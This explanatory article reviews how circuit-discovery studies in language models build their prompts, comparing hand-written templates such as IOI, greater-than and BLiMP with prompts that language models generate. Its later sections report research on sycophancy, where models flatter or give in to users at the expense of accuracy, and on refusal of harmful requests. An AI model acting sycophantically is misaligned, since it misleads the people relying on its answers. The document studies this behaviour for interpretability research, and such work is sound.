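# Language-model-generated prompts and hand-written templates as data for finding circuits in language models

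## What does a circuit study need from its prompts?

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it fits as the next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal parts produce those scores. In circuit studies, one of the field's main lines of work, researchers choose one narrow task, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for a circuit, a small set of the model's components and connections that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on that task.

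To find a circuit, researchers typically need hundreds or thousands of prompts that all require the same behaviour from the model. They can write a few sentences with gaps and have a program fill the gaps from word lists, or they can have a language model write some or all of the text. The choice may affect the circuit they find.

### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at one token position at a time. Each component adds its output to a running total, and every later component reads from that total. Circuit researchers therefore treat the model as a graph, and a circuit is a subgraph of it. The heads and MLP blocks are the nodes, and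 each node has a connection, or edge, to every node downstream of it.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this literature studies, has 156 components: 12 attention heads and one MLP block in each of its 12 layers. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in the model. This count includes edges from the input and to the output, and treats each head's query, key and value inputs as separate. A useful circuit keeps very few of these edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, aimed for 1 to 2%, or roughly 325 to 650 edges.

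### One pair of prompts, three runs

The best-known task is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced to a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to"

The right continuation is "Mary". Researchers usually measure the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here "John". GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 prompts that a program made by filling in 15 hand-written templates. A difference of that size means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

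This is the clean prompt. Its corrupted partner has a third name in place of the second "John":

"When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to"

Mary and John now appear once each, and nothing in the sentence favours either name. The model gives them roughly equal probability, so the logit difference falls to around zero. The store, the apple and the grammar are unchanged. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this third-name swap for its circuit comparisons, and the templates in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) follow the same pattern.

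Activation patching uses the pair to test one component at a time. An activation is the vector of numbers that a component outputs, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one from the clean run.

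Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 0.7 in the patched run. The patch restored 0.7 of 3.5, or 20%, so the component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

Researchers also patch the other way, putting corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions test different things. Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while breaking it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If a late head requires signals from two earlier heads, restoring only one of them doesn't bring the behaviour back, but breaking either one does damage. If one signal is enough, restoring either head brings the behaviour back, and breaking only one does no damage.

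Patching in either direction detects only what differs between the two prompts. A head that tracks the grammar of giving produces the same activation whether John or Bob gives the apple, so patching that activation from one run to the other changes nothing.

### From scores to a circuit

Patching every edge of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs would take more than 32 million runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace the experiment with an estimate, the attribution score. For an edge with activation $a$ and a metric $L$ such as the logit difference, it is

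$$(a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. The first factor is how far the activation moves between the prompts, and the second is how steeply the output responds to a small movement. Take an activation of two numbers that goes from (2, 0) to (0, 1), with gradient (0.5, −0.1). The score is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.1) = −1.1, an estimate that corrupting this edge would lower the logit difference by 1.1.

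Edge attribution patching (EAP) computes this score for all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs (they use five), because the gradient at the clean prompt can be near zero even when the full change from clean to corrupted affects the output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which actually patches the edges. It works back from the output to the input, corrupting one edge at a time, and permanently removes each edge whose corruption changes the output by less than a threshold.

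In a small model that completes Python documentation strings, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP's estimated effects and the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). EAP still did better overall than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had already worked out by hand, which is partly why it became widely used.

One pair of prompts is not enough to identify a circuit for a task. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the common workflow. Researchers score every edge on every example, average the scores over the dataset, and rank the edges. They then keep the smallest top-ranked set that reproduces enough of the behaviour, generally 80% or more.

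Averaging scores over prompts makes the result depend directly on the make-up of the dataset. An edge that scores 0.4 on a quarter of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.1, and ranks below an edge that scores 0.15 on every prompt. If that quarter is one of four sentence patterns, doubling its share of the prompts raises the first edge's average to 0.2 and reverses the ranking. When researchers average signed scores, an edge that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half averages 0. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat a circuit as an estimate from a finite sample, which changes with the sample.

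### How much of the behaviour the circuit keeps

Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that remains when corrupted activations replace everything outside the circuit. Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both define it as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the mean logit difference, $G$ the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, in which every edge carries its corrupted activation. If the whole model scores 3.6, the empty circuit 0.4 and the circuit 2.8, then faithfulness is (2.8 − 0.4) / (3.6 − 0.4) = 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the omitted edges were lowering the logit difference, and it can also fall below 0.

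Older figures do not always use this formula. Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance because its logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56. They did not subtract the empty circuit's logit difference, and they replaced the components outside the circuit with averages over corrupted prompts from the same template.

Studies usually use the same kind of prompt to find a circuit and to test it. If all the prompts come from one set of templates, a high score on held-out prompts shows that the circuit works when the names and places change, but gives no evidence about whether it works on sentences that don't follow those templates.

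### How alike two circuits are

Researchers need a measure of similarity to test whether two sources of prompts lead to the same circuit. They usually use edge overlap, or the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 1,000 edges each, with 500 in common, have an index of 500/1,500, or 0.33, even though each shares half its edges with the other.

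Some overlap arises by chance. If two random circuits each contain 5% of the edges in GPT-2 small, each has about 1,625. They share about 81 of these and have about 3,168 between them, for an index of 0.026. Mahale gives the general formula as $k/(2|E| - k)$, for circuits of $k$ edges in a model with $|E|$ edges. The index rises with circuit size, from 0.003 for random circuits of 200 edges to 0.33 for random circuits that each contain half the model's edges. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna et al., 2025) uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing cards without putting them back, to calculate the probability of any particular number of shared edges.

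Beating chance is a weak test, as Mahale points out. A stricter test compares the difference between two circuits with the noise floor, which is the difference that arises from resampling the same data. The index also falls when circuits differ in size. A circuit lying entirely inside another that is four times as large scores 0.25, so *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds a separate measure of containment. High overlap also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Hanna and colleagues found that the components of EAP and EAP-IG circuits both overlapped heavily with those of reference circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful.

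### What the prompts have to satisfy

The model must be able to do the task, because otherwise $m(G)$ and $m(\varnothing)$ are nearly equal and the denominator of the faithfulness ratio is close to zero. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 small got 92% of IOI prompts right but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions, so it is a reasonable model for studying an IOI circuit but a poor one for studying a multiple-choice circuit. The competing answers should be single tokens, since the logit difference compares the scores of two tokens. The clean and corrupted prompts should have the same number of tokens, because the attribution score subtracts activations position by position. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, grades a dataset on all of these points before the search starts.

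Careful template authors can guarantee the single tokens and the matched lengths in advance. With text from a language model, somebody has to check.

The prompts also have to represent the task, which is harder to test. The search procedure can't use a task's name, such as "indirect object identification", to determine which skill is meant. Conmy and colleagues take a task to be "defined by a set of prompts" on which the model's predictions show a pattern, together with a second set in which the task is absent. Mueller and colleagues add that the corrupted prompt and the metric help define the task. They note that swapping in a random name changes the task to choosing the indirect object over a random name.

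Rai and colleagues mixed, in equal parts, two sets of fixed-format prompts, sums such as "10 + 50 =" and questions about which object is in which box. They ran EAP-IG on the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. This produced a single circuit, and nothing in the procedure indicated that the prompts covered two tasks. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, while the circuit found from the sums alone had scored −0.17 on the boxes.

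The same limit applies to accidents of wording. If every prompt in a dataset opens with two names joined by "and", the method can't distinguish a general circuit for IOI from one that works only on sentences with that opening. Only prompts with other openings could separate the two, so it matters where the prompts come from.

### Two sources and four degrees

A template is a hand-written sentence with slots that a program fills from word lists. A generated prompt is one that a language model, the generator, has written wholly or partly. The generator can be different from the studied model, whose circuit the researchers want to find, and the two often differ greatly in size. The generator's involvement varies, and it helps to separate four degrees of it.

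| Degree | The researcher supplies | The generator supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Filling slots | The sentence patterns | Names, objects, places |
| Writing templates | A description of the task, and often the word lists | Sentence patterns with slots |
| Paraphrasing | Finished prompts | New wordings of them |
| Writing whole prompts or pairs | A description of the task, perhaps with examples | The clean prompt, and sometimes the corrupted one |

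Mueller and colleagues used slot filling to build their IOI data. They combined 43 templates with 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. Some of the words came from the original IOI dataset, and ChatGPT supplied the others, which the researchers checked by hand. In one prompt, Nick and John spend some time at a car dealership, and Nick offers a nail to somebody. The words may be odd, but a person still wrote the sentence pattern, and the data behave as template data in a circuit search.

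When the generator writes the templates, a dataset can have many more sentence patterns, and each pattern still keeps its slots in fixed positions. Paraphrasing a prompt can change those positions. A paraphrase might read "John had an apple, and at the store, where he had gone with Mary, he gave it to", which has the same answer but names John only once. The IOI circuit depends on a repeated name, which this prompt lacks, and checking only the answer would not reveal that.

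When a language model generates whole prompts, either a program or the generator can make the corrupted version of each one. If a program swaps one name for another of the same token length, the two prompts differ only in that name. If the generator writes both prompts, it may also change a verb or add a comma, and the attribution scores will then include the studied model's response to those changes. The two methods could therefore produce different circuits even if the clean prompts were identical.

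## What do hand-written templates control, and what do they build in?

The IOI dataset of Wang and colleagues, which many later circuit studies reuse or adapt, shows how much a template author has to fix. It has 15 sentence frames, 100 English first names, and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects. One frame reads "Then, B and A went to the PLACE. B gave a OBJECT to A". B is the subject, who gives the object, and A is the recipient, whose name the model has to supply at the end. Each frame has a second version with the first two names swapped. Every name, place and object is one token long.

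### What each restriction is for

Names are the possible answers, so they have to be single tokens for the logit difference to work. If names took two tokens, two different names could start with the same token.

Places and objects are never the answer, but their length matters because it shifts the position of every token after them. Wang and colleagues replaced heads outside the circuit with averages calculated separately for each token position, over prompts with three unrelated names. These averages remove information about particular names and keep what all the prompts have in common. This requires position alignment, meaning that the same token position plays the same role in every prompt. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the second "John" is the tenth token, counting the comma. A two-token place would make it the eleventh and the comma the tenth, so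 the average at position ten would mix a head's response to a name with its response to a comma.

The one-token rule aligns prompts within a frame, but different frames put different words at the same position, so Wang and colleagues never averaged across frames. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that only five single-token roles appear in every IOI frame: the recipient, the two mentions of the subject, the token after the first mention, and the last token. To find circuits that distinguish between positions, they had to treat the two name orders as separate datasets. GPT-2 small got 92.5% of prompts right when the recipient came first and 87.1% when the subject did. Averaging position-specific scores over prompts of unequal length requires a further layer of labels, called a schema.

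If the prompts used only one name order, a model could be right on every prompt by always copying the name in the same position. Using both orders prevents this shortcut from working. Drawing names at random averages out the model's preferences for particular names over many prompts. If GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" more readily than "John" whatever the sentence, this raises the logit difference when Mary is the recipient and lowers it when she is the subject.

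Because templates fix the wording, Wang and colleagues could also separate two kinds of information that ordinary text mixes together. Four heads in the IOI circuit steer later heads away from the subject's name, and they could do this by passing on either the name itself or its position in the sentence. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Using prompts with new names in the same positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Using prompts with the same names but the first two swapped lowered it to −0.99, so the model now scored the wrong name higher. The heads pass on both kinds of information, and position has the larger effect. The experiment needs prompts that change only the names or only their order, and a program can generate any number of these from a template.

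### Years and verbs

The greater-than task uses a single template. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. Their program fills the template with one of 120 nouns for things that have duration, the first two digits of both years (11 to 17), and the last two digits of the start year (02 to 98).

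Tokenization determined which years the researchers could use. GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but keeps 1700 as one token, so "17" followed by a separate "00" never occurs in ordinary data. The researchers therefore left out all single-token years. They also left out the highest and lowest of the remaining years in each century as start years, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong ending. In the corrupted prompt, the start year ends in "01", which makes almost any ending a later year.

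The logit difference between two tokens is not a natural measure when several answers are right, so the researchers added up the probabilities of all later years and subtracted those of all the others. On 10,000 prompts this difference averaged 81.7 percentage points, so GPT-2 small does the task well. But the probabilities dropped for end years more than 15 to 20 years after the start, probably because wars and dynasties in the training data have typical lengths. The last MLP block in the circuit seems to favour roughly the first 50 years after the start. The wording of the frame therefore also brings in the ability to estimate how long events last, and a circuit for the task includes some of that ability.

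For subject-verb agreement, the clean and corrupted prompts need to differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, the clean prompt might be "The book on the table" and the corrupted one "The books on the table". Any singular verb correctly continues the clean prompt, so the measure compares singular verbs as a group with plural verbs as a group.

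### Each model needs its own word lists

Model families use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so a word list that satisfies the one-token rule for GPT-2 may break it for another model. Haklay and colleagues ran the greater-than prompts on Llama-3-8B, a model roughly 70 times the size of GPT-2 small, and it got 0% right, while GPT-2 small got 100%. Llama-3 splits a four-digit year into three digits and one digit, so 1741 becomes "174" and "1". Its training data presumably never contained the token "17" followed by another two-digit token. Llama-3-8B continued the prompts with blank space, so its score isn't evidence that it can't compare two years.

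Arithmetic prompts have a similar problem. Of the four models that Mueller and colleagues tested, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1 8B treat a numeric answer as one token, while Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 split it into digits, so 38, the answer to 13 + 25, becomes two tokens.

The usual remedy is to filter the lists again for each model. In *S³martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) started from the original IOI words for GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B. For each model, they kept only the names and place-object pairs that its tokenizer leaves whole, put every valid combination into one frame, and drew 1,000 prompts with equal numbers from each place-object pair.

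In the same study, an acronym task required a stricter filter. Its prompts give three capitalised words and the first two letters of their acronym. A word was usable only if the tokenizer split it into exactly two tokens, the first being its capital letter, and any letter without such a word dropped out. Filtering left the models with slightly different datasets, so a small difference between their circuits could come from the words rather than the models.

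### Scaling the design to 40,000 prompts

The MIB benchmark extends the IOI design with more frames and much longer word lists. Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 prompts in four sets of 10,000: one for finding circuits, one for tuning methods, a public test and a private test. Each set has its own templates and word lists, with no overlap. Researchers never see the private test and have to upload their circuits to get a score on it. Its names and objects appear in none of the public prompts, so a circuit that depends on particular names or objects should do worse there.

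MIB relaxes the one-token rule by allowing places longer than one token, such as "car dealership". Mueller and colleagues checked that every name is a single token in all the models they tested. Positions therefore don't align from one prompt to the next, but they align within each clean and corrupted pair because only a name changes. This is enough for methods that compare the two prompts of a pair.

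Even with longer lists, the frames suit some models better than others. Qwen-2.5 0.5B got 99% of the IOI prompts right and GPT-2 small got 92%, but Gemma-2 2B got 82% and the much larger Llama-3.1 8B only 69%. Any continuation other than the expected name counts as an error in this test, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model chose the wrong person.

### The case for templates

A program puts the names into each template, so the right answer to every prompt can be worked out from their positions without a human annotator. MIB stores each prompt with its template, the words that fill it, the answer, and eight altered versions, each made by a known change to the names. When only one name changes, any difference in the model's activations must come from that change.

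A program can also balance a dataset exactly. For the arithmetic task, Mueller and colleagues put all pairs of one-digit and two-digit numbers into six wordings, which gave about 75,000 prompts. This keeps a writer's preferences from making some numbers more common than others. They restricted subtraction to positive results to keep the answers to one token where possible.

Anyone with the same frames, word lists and random seed gets the same prompts, down to the token. Making more prompts also takes almost no work. The original IOI names form 9,900 ordered pairs, and with 15 frames and two name orders they make 297,000 prompts without any change to the place or object. But every prompt still follows one of the same 15 sentence patterns, so a larger sample reduces the random error in the average scores without adding evidence about other patterns.

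### What the IOI frames never vary

All 15 frames join the two names with "and" and end in "to". Thirteen use the verb "give". In every frame, the subject's name appears twice and the recipient's name appears only once before the answer.

As a result, several rules give the right answer on every prompt. A model could output the name that occurs only once, the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, or the name that didn't appear most recently. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a version of the first rule, with three steps: find all the names, remove any that occur more than once, and output the one that remains.

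They tested this description by adding a sentence that repeats the recipient's name, such as "Mary had a good day", before John gives something away. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 small preferred the subject's name on 23% of the prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about the subject instead, the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64. The model therefore responds to repetition, as the description predicts. But it still preferred the right name on 77% of the prompts, even though a model that only removed repeated names would have none left to output.

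That experiment measured only the full model. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested both the full model and the circuit on two new sets of 200 template prompts each. The DoubleIO prompts add "Mary was happy" after the opening clause, so that both names occur twice. The TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary occurs three times and John twice. The researchers interpret the published algorithm as removing the most repeated name, so it should have no clear answer on DoubleIO prompts and should output "John", the wrong name, on TripleIO prompts.

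| | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the algorithm predicts | Mary | None | John |
| Full model, logit difference | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Published circuit, logit difference | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| Published circuit divided by full model | 0.90 | 1.29 | 2.59 |
| Circuit fitted to each prompt type, logit difference | 3.12 | 1.62 | 0.97 |

The full model did worse with each extra mention of Mary but still preferred the right name. A logit difference of 2.12 makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John", and one of 1.23 makes it about three times as probable. The published circuit hardly declined at all. On TripleIO its logit difference was more than two and a half times the model's, so it had stopped being a good account of what the model does. (Nainani and colleagues' faithfulness figure is this simple ratio, without subtracting the empty circuit.)

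They traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test circuits. Some heads in the circuit detect repeated names. In the published version, only the second "John" has a path into these heads, because the prompts used to find the circuit contain no second "Mary". The test replaces all activations outside the circuit with averages, so the heads receive information about John's repetition but none about Mary's. They then suppress "John", which is always correct. One of the later heads attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

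Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits that the model uses on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. The DoubleIO circuit has all 110 original edges plus 10 that carry information from the second "Mary", so its edge overlap with the original is 92% (110/120). The TripleIO circuit has another 10 for the third "Mary", which lowers the overlap to 85% (110/130). The added edges lower the circuit's logit difference on DoubleIO from 2.72 to 1.62, which makes the circuit worse at the task but more like the model. Nainani and colleagues began from the published circuit and looked for things to add, which favours high overlap. However, they also measured the effect of every head on the new prompts and found no new head that mattered enough to include.

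The list of heads thus still held after the frame changed, but the three-step algorithm and the list of edges did not. The missing edges start from words that never occur in the original dataset, so nobody could have found them there. New names would not have exposed the gap either, since the published circuit still reproduced 90% of the model's logit difference on fresh prompts from the original pattern.

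The new prompts also vary which name comes first in the sentence. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when Mary is first, and one early head attends mainly to whichever name comes first. How the model decides which of two repeated names to suppress is only partly explained.

### Few structures and odd meanings

Linguists have debated the same trade-off over tests of grammar. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, used templates to make 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The researchers chose templates because they needed enough ungrammatical sentences and wanted each pair to isolate one rule. An earlier dataset got its errors by machine-translating sentences into another language and back, so its makers couldn't control the kind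 or number of errors. Twenty people judged a sample of pairs from each BLiMP set, and the majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of them.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) objects that the sentences within each set have nearly the same structure. In four of the six sets on subject-verb agreement, the verb directly follows its subject. The other two put a distracting noun between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. A model could therefore pass all six by making the verb agree with the first noun, without any knowledge of grammatical structure.

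To measure the problem, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote simple rules about word order and particular words, choosing a rule to suit each set of sentence pairs. These rules got 84% of BLiMP right and 94% of Zorro, a similar test with a simpler vocabulary. In one Zorro set, picking the sentence whose third-last word is "the" gives the right answer every time. The rules show that shortcuts exist, but Vázquez Martínez and colleagues don't claim that language models use them. The existence of a shortcut is still a problem for circuit studies, because on prompts where the first noun is always the subject, a circuit for agreeing with the first noun would be as faithful as one for agreeing with the subject.

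Their other objection is that random filling produces sentences with implausible meanings, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues give this example themselves and reply that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) states the condition: if two sentences express the same message, comparing their probabilities can reveal which is grammatical, however unlikely the message is.

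The same reasoning applies to attribution scores, since a feature that is the same in both prompts of a pair receives no score of its own. But Vázquez Martínez and colleagues ask how anyone can rule out that the odd meaning interacts with the grammatical contrast. Even when both prompts mention glaciers, a model may not process the rest of the sentence as it would in ordinary text.

They prefer a collection of examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, with 519 sentence types and eight plausible, hand-made sentences of each. It covers far more structures than BLiMP but has only about 4,150 sentences, compared with BLiMP's 67,000 pairs. Eight sentences per type is very few for a method that averages scores over hundreds of prompts of the same kind.

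Odd sentences can also help test whether a model has learned grammar. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) gives the example of a sentence about dogs playing in a neighbourhood park, where the model has to choose between "bark" and "barks". Because dogs bark and parks don't, the model could pick out the subject from the meanings of the words alone. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed this cue by replacing the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type. The dogs might become ideas "rowing in the lamp economy". They tested recurrent networks, an older design than transformers, which did somewhat worse on the nonsense than on the original sentences. The drop was smaller than one would expect if the models had relied on meaning alone, which is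 evidence that they had learned some grammar.

IOI templates benefit from the same randomness. When a program draws the names, place and object independently, the place and object don't make either person the more likely recipient. A fluent writer, however, could easily produce "Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to", where Mary's thirst alone reveals the answer.

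## How are prompts generated with a language model, and how varied and natural are they?

The template tasks so far fit into a sentence or two and have short answers, but many behaviours that safety researchers want to explain need longer prompts and answers. One example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It can appear in feedback on a business plan or advice about a medical treatment, and users can press for agreement by paying compliments, getting upset or citing an expert. No short template covers all these situations, and writing hundreds of them by hand takes a long time, so some researchers ask a language model to write them.

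Templates can still cover a narrow version of sycophancy. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used the template "I believe the answer to 'q' is w. Am I correct?", where q is a quiz question and w is a right or wrong answer. Pandey divided 400 pairs of quiz items between this template and a true-or-false template, then ranked the attention heads of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, separately for each template. Thirteen of the top 15 heads were the same. Zeroing all 13 raised the model's sycophancy rate from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%.

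The factual frame gives every prompt a known right answer, but it leaves out flattery, emotional pressure and matters of opinion. For opinions, Pandey used another 300 pairs about contested claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". The paper calls these pairs "generated", which could mean by a language model or by a program. Many of the same heads ranked highly on these pairs, but zeroing the shared heads changed agreement only slightly, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. A circuit found with the factual frame therefore can't be treated as a circuit for sycophancy in general.

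### A grid of situations

To cover more of the behaviour, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write social situations of two to four sentences. They crossed eight contexts, such as work, family and healthcare, with eight kinds of pressure, such as flattery, appeals to authority and the risk of conflict. They aimed for about 20 situations for each of the 64 combinations. In one workplace situation, a manager presents misleading quarterly results as accurate and asks you to sign off on them.

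This design should give about 1,280 situations, but Jain and colleagues mention 1,000 in one place and analysed activations for only 948. They also scored 5,000 responses under five personas, which fits 1,000 situations. It seems that the original grid was never full and that another 52 situations dropped out before the activation analysis. The paper explains neither gap and doesn't print the instructions to GPT-4o-mini. The 332 missing situations would fill more than 16 cells. If they are spread evenly, each cell still has about 15 situations and the gaps matter little. If GPT-4o-mini did poorly on particular combinations, some cells could be nearly empty, and averages over the dataset would give them little weight.

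Jain and colleagues asked whether Gemma-2-9B has distinct internal states for three kinds of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval, and giving in to avoid conflict. They paired every situation with four fixed personas, one for each kind of sycophancy and one for a balanced, honest person. The persona goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. For each situation, they subtracted the activations under the honest persona from those under each of the other three. Both prompts contain the same situation, so whatever GPT-4o-mini put into it largely cancels out, and the remaining difference comes from the persona.

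A simple classifier could then tell the three kinds apart perfectly from layer 14 onward. A language model that judged only the written responses picked the right persona from five options 57.8% of the time.

Jain and colleagues mainly studied directions in activation space. They also tested 96 attention heads by switching them off and found 26 that mattered more for the warm persona than for the other two. But even the ten most important heads together accounted for less than 5% of their layer's effect on the output, and the researchers traced no edges, so the result falls well short of a circuit.

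### What a grid controls

A grid sets the topic and the kind of pressure but leaves the wording to the language model. It allows more variation than a template, which fixes nearly every word, and less than free writing, in which the model also chooses the topic.

The labels on the grid let researchers compare its parts. Jain and colleagues found that flattery and appeals to status drew the most sycophantic responses, and moral arguments drew the fewest. Situations among friends or at school drew more of them than situations in community life. If the prompts had been written freely, someone would have had to label every situation afterwards to make these comparisons.

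A grid also allows stricter tests, such as finding a direction or circuit using seven kinds of pressure and testing it on the eighth. Jain and colleagues instead held out a fifth of the situations, so their test set has the same contexts and pressures as the rest of the data. Their near-perfect scores are evidence that the result extends to new situations within those contexts and pressures.

Features that the grid doesn't label can vary freely. The quarterly results situation addresses the reader as "you", and the manager in it wants approval for a misleading report. Another situation describes a patient named Sarah, who privately worries about the treatment while her doctor praises her. Nobody in Sarah's situation has said anything false, and the pressure is to keep quiet. A model might process these two situations quite differently, but the grid can't show whether it does because it doesn't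 label grammatical person or the presence of a false claim.

### Fixed wrappers and repeated rewriting

Refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmful requests, raises a similar problem because such requests take many forms. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, gave GPT-4 and Google's Gemini a few examples from each of five categories, such as piracy and scams. They asked the two models to write user requests that a model would plausibly refuse, with no disclaimers, moral framing or mention of safety rules. They then combined the output into a set of 100 requests per category.

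The requests are free-form text, but Sharma and colleagues put each one into three fixed wrappers. The first tells the studied model to comply with whatever the user asks, and the second, its contrast, tells it to follow safety policies strictly. The third asks for an answer in line with safety policies and is used to measure the model's decision. All three ask the model to begin with "REFUSE" or "COMPLY", so requests of any length or style have the same two possible answers. This solves one of the main difficulties of using free-form text in a circuit study, which is finding two short answers to compare.

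Sharma and colleagues used the pairs to find a subspace, a small set of directions, for each category in six models. They then removed one category's subspace and measured how far the decision shifted. In Gemma-2-9B, the average shift was 4.3 for the removed category and 3.8 for the others, so the effect was hardly specific to the target category. They did not look for the components that produce the refusals.

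A language model can also generate data by repeatedly rewriting a response. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used prompts from the Anthropic sycophancy dataset, each of which describes a person who asks a multiple-choice question and suggests which answer that person would like. For each prompt, a language model wrote a neutral response and rewrote it three times, each time making the latest version more sycophantic. It then did the same in the opposite direction, which gave seven responses per prompt, from strongly opposed to strongly sycophantic.

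Bohacek and colleagues used these series to pick out features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits each activation into a few active features out of 65,536 possible ones. They kept the features whose average strength never fell from one level to the next. A feature for something else, such as politeness, would also pass this test if that quality increased with every rewrite. So they measured politeness, hedging, sentiment and length at all seven levels, and found that style changed only modestly while judged sycophancy rose steeply. However, the responses in the middle of the scale, which were meant to be neutral, already leaned sycophantic.

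Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three more sets of scenarios for a test on topics that the original dataset lacked: culture, policy outside the United States, and office life.

### Model-written database requests

*TinySQL* (Quirke, Neo and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for circuit research that contains both template and generated prompts for the same task, translating requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For "Show me the salary from employees", the right output is "SELECT salary FROM employees". Most of the dataset comes from 50 templates, which a program fills from lists of 200 table names and 300 column names. In some subsets, the program also swaps many of the names for synonyms so that the model can't copy them from the request.

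The researchers generated one subset, CS1-Nat, with language models from the company Gretel. They supplied about 100 table names and 60 opening phrases, such as "Retrieve the". In a series of steps, the models then generated column names, selected which ones to request, and wrote the request, the table definition and the query. A program checked that the code was valid.

This dataset is also a grid, pairing tables with opening phrases. It has about 6,000 cells and 100,000 examples, or roughly 17 per cell. The list of openings is only slightly longer than the list of 50 templates, so the extra variety must come mostly from the column names and from the wording the generator adds after each opening. Quirke and colleagues made a natural subset only for the simplest kind of query, because they found it hard to guarantee the data's quality.

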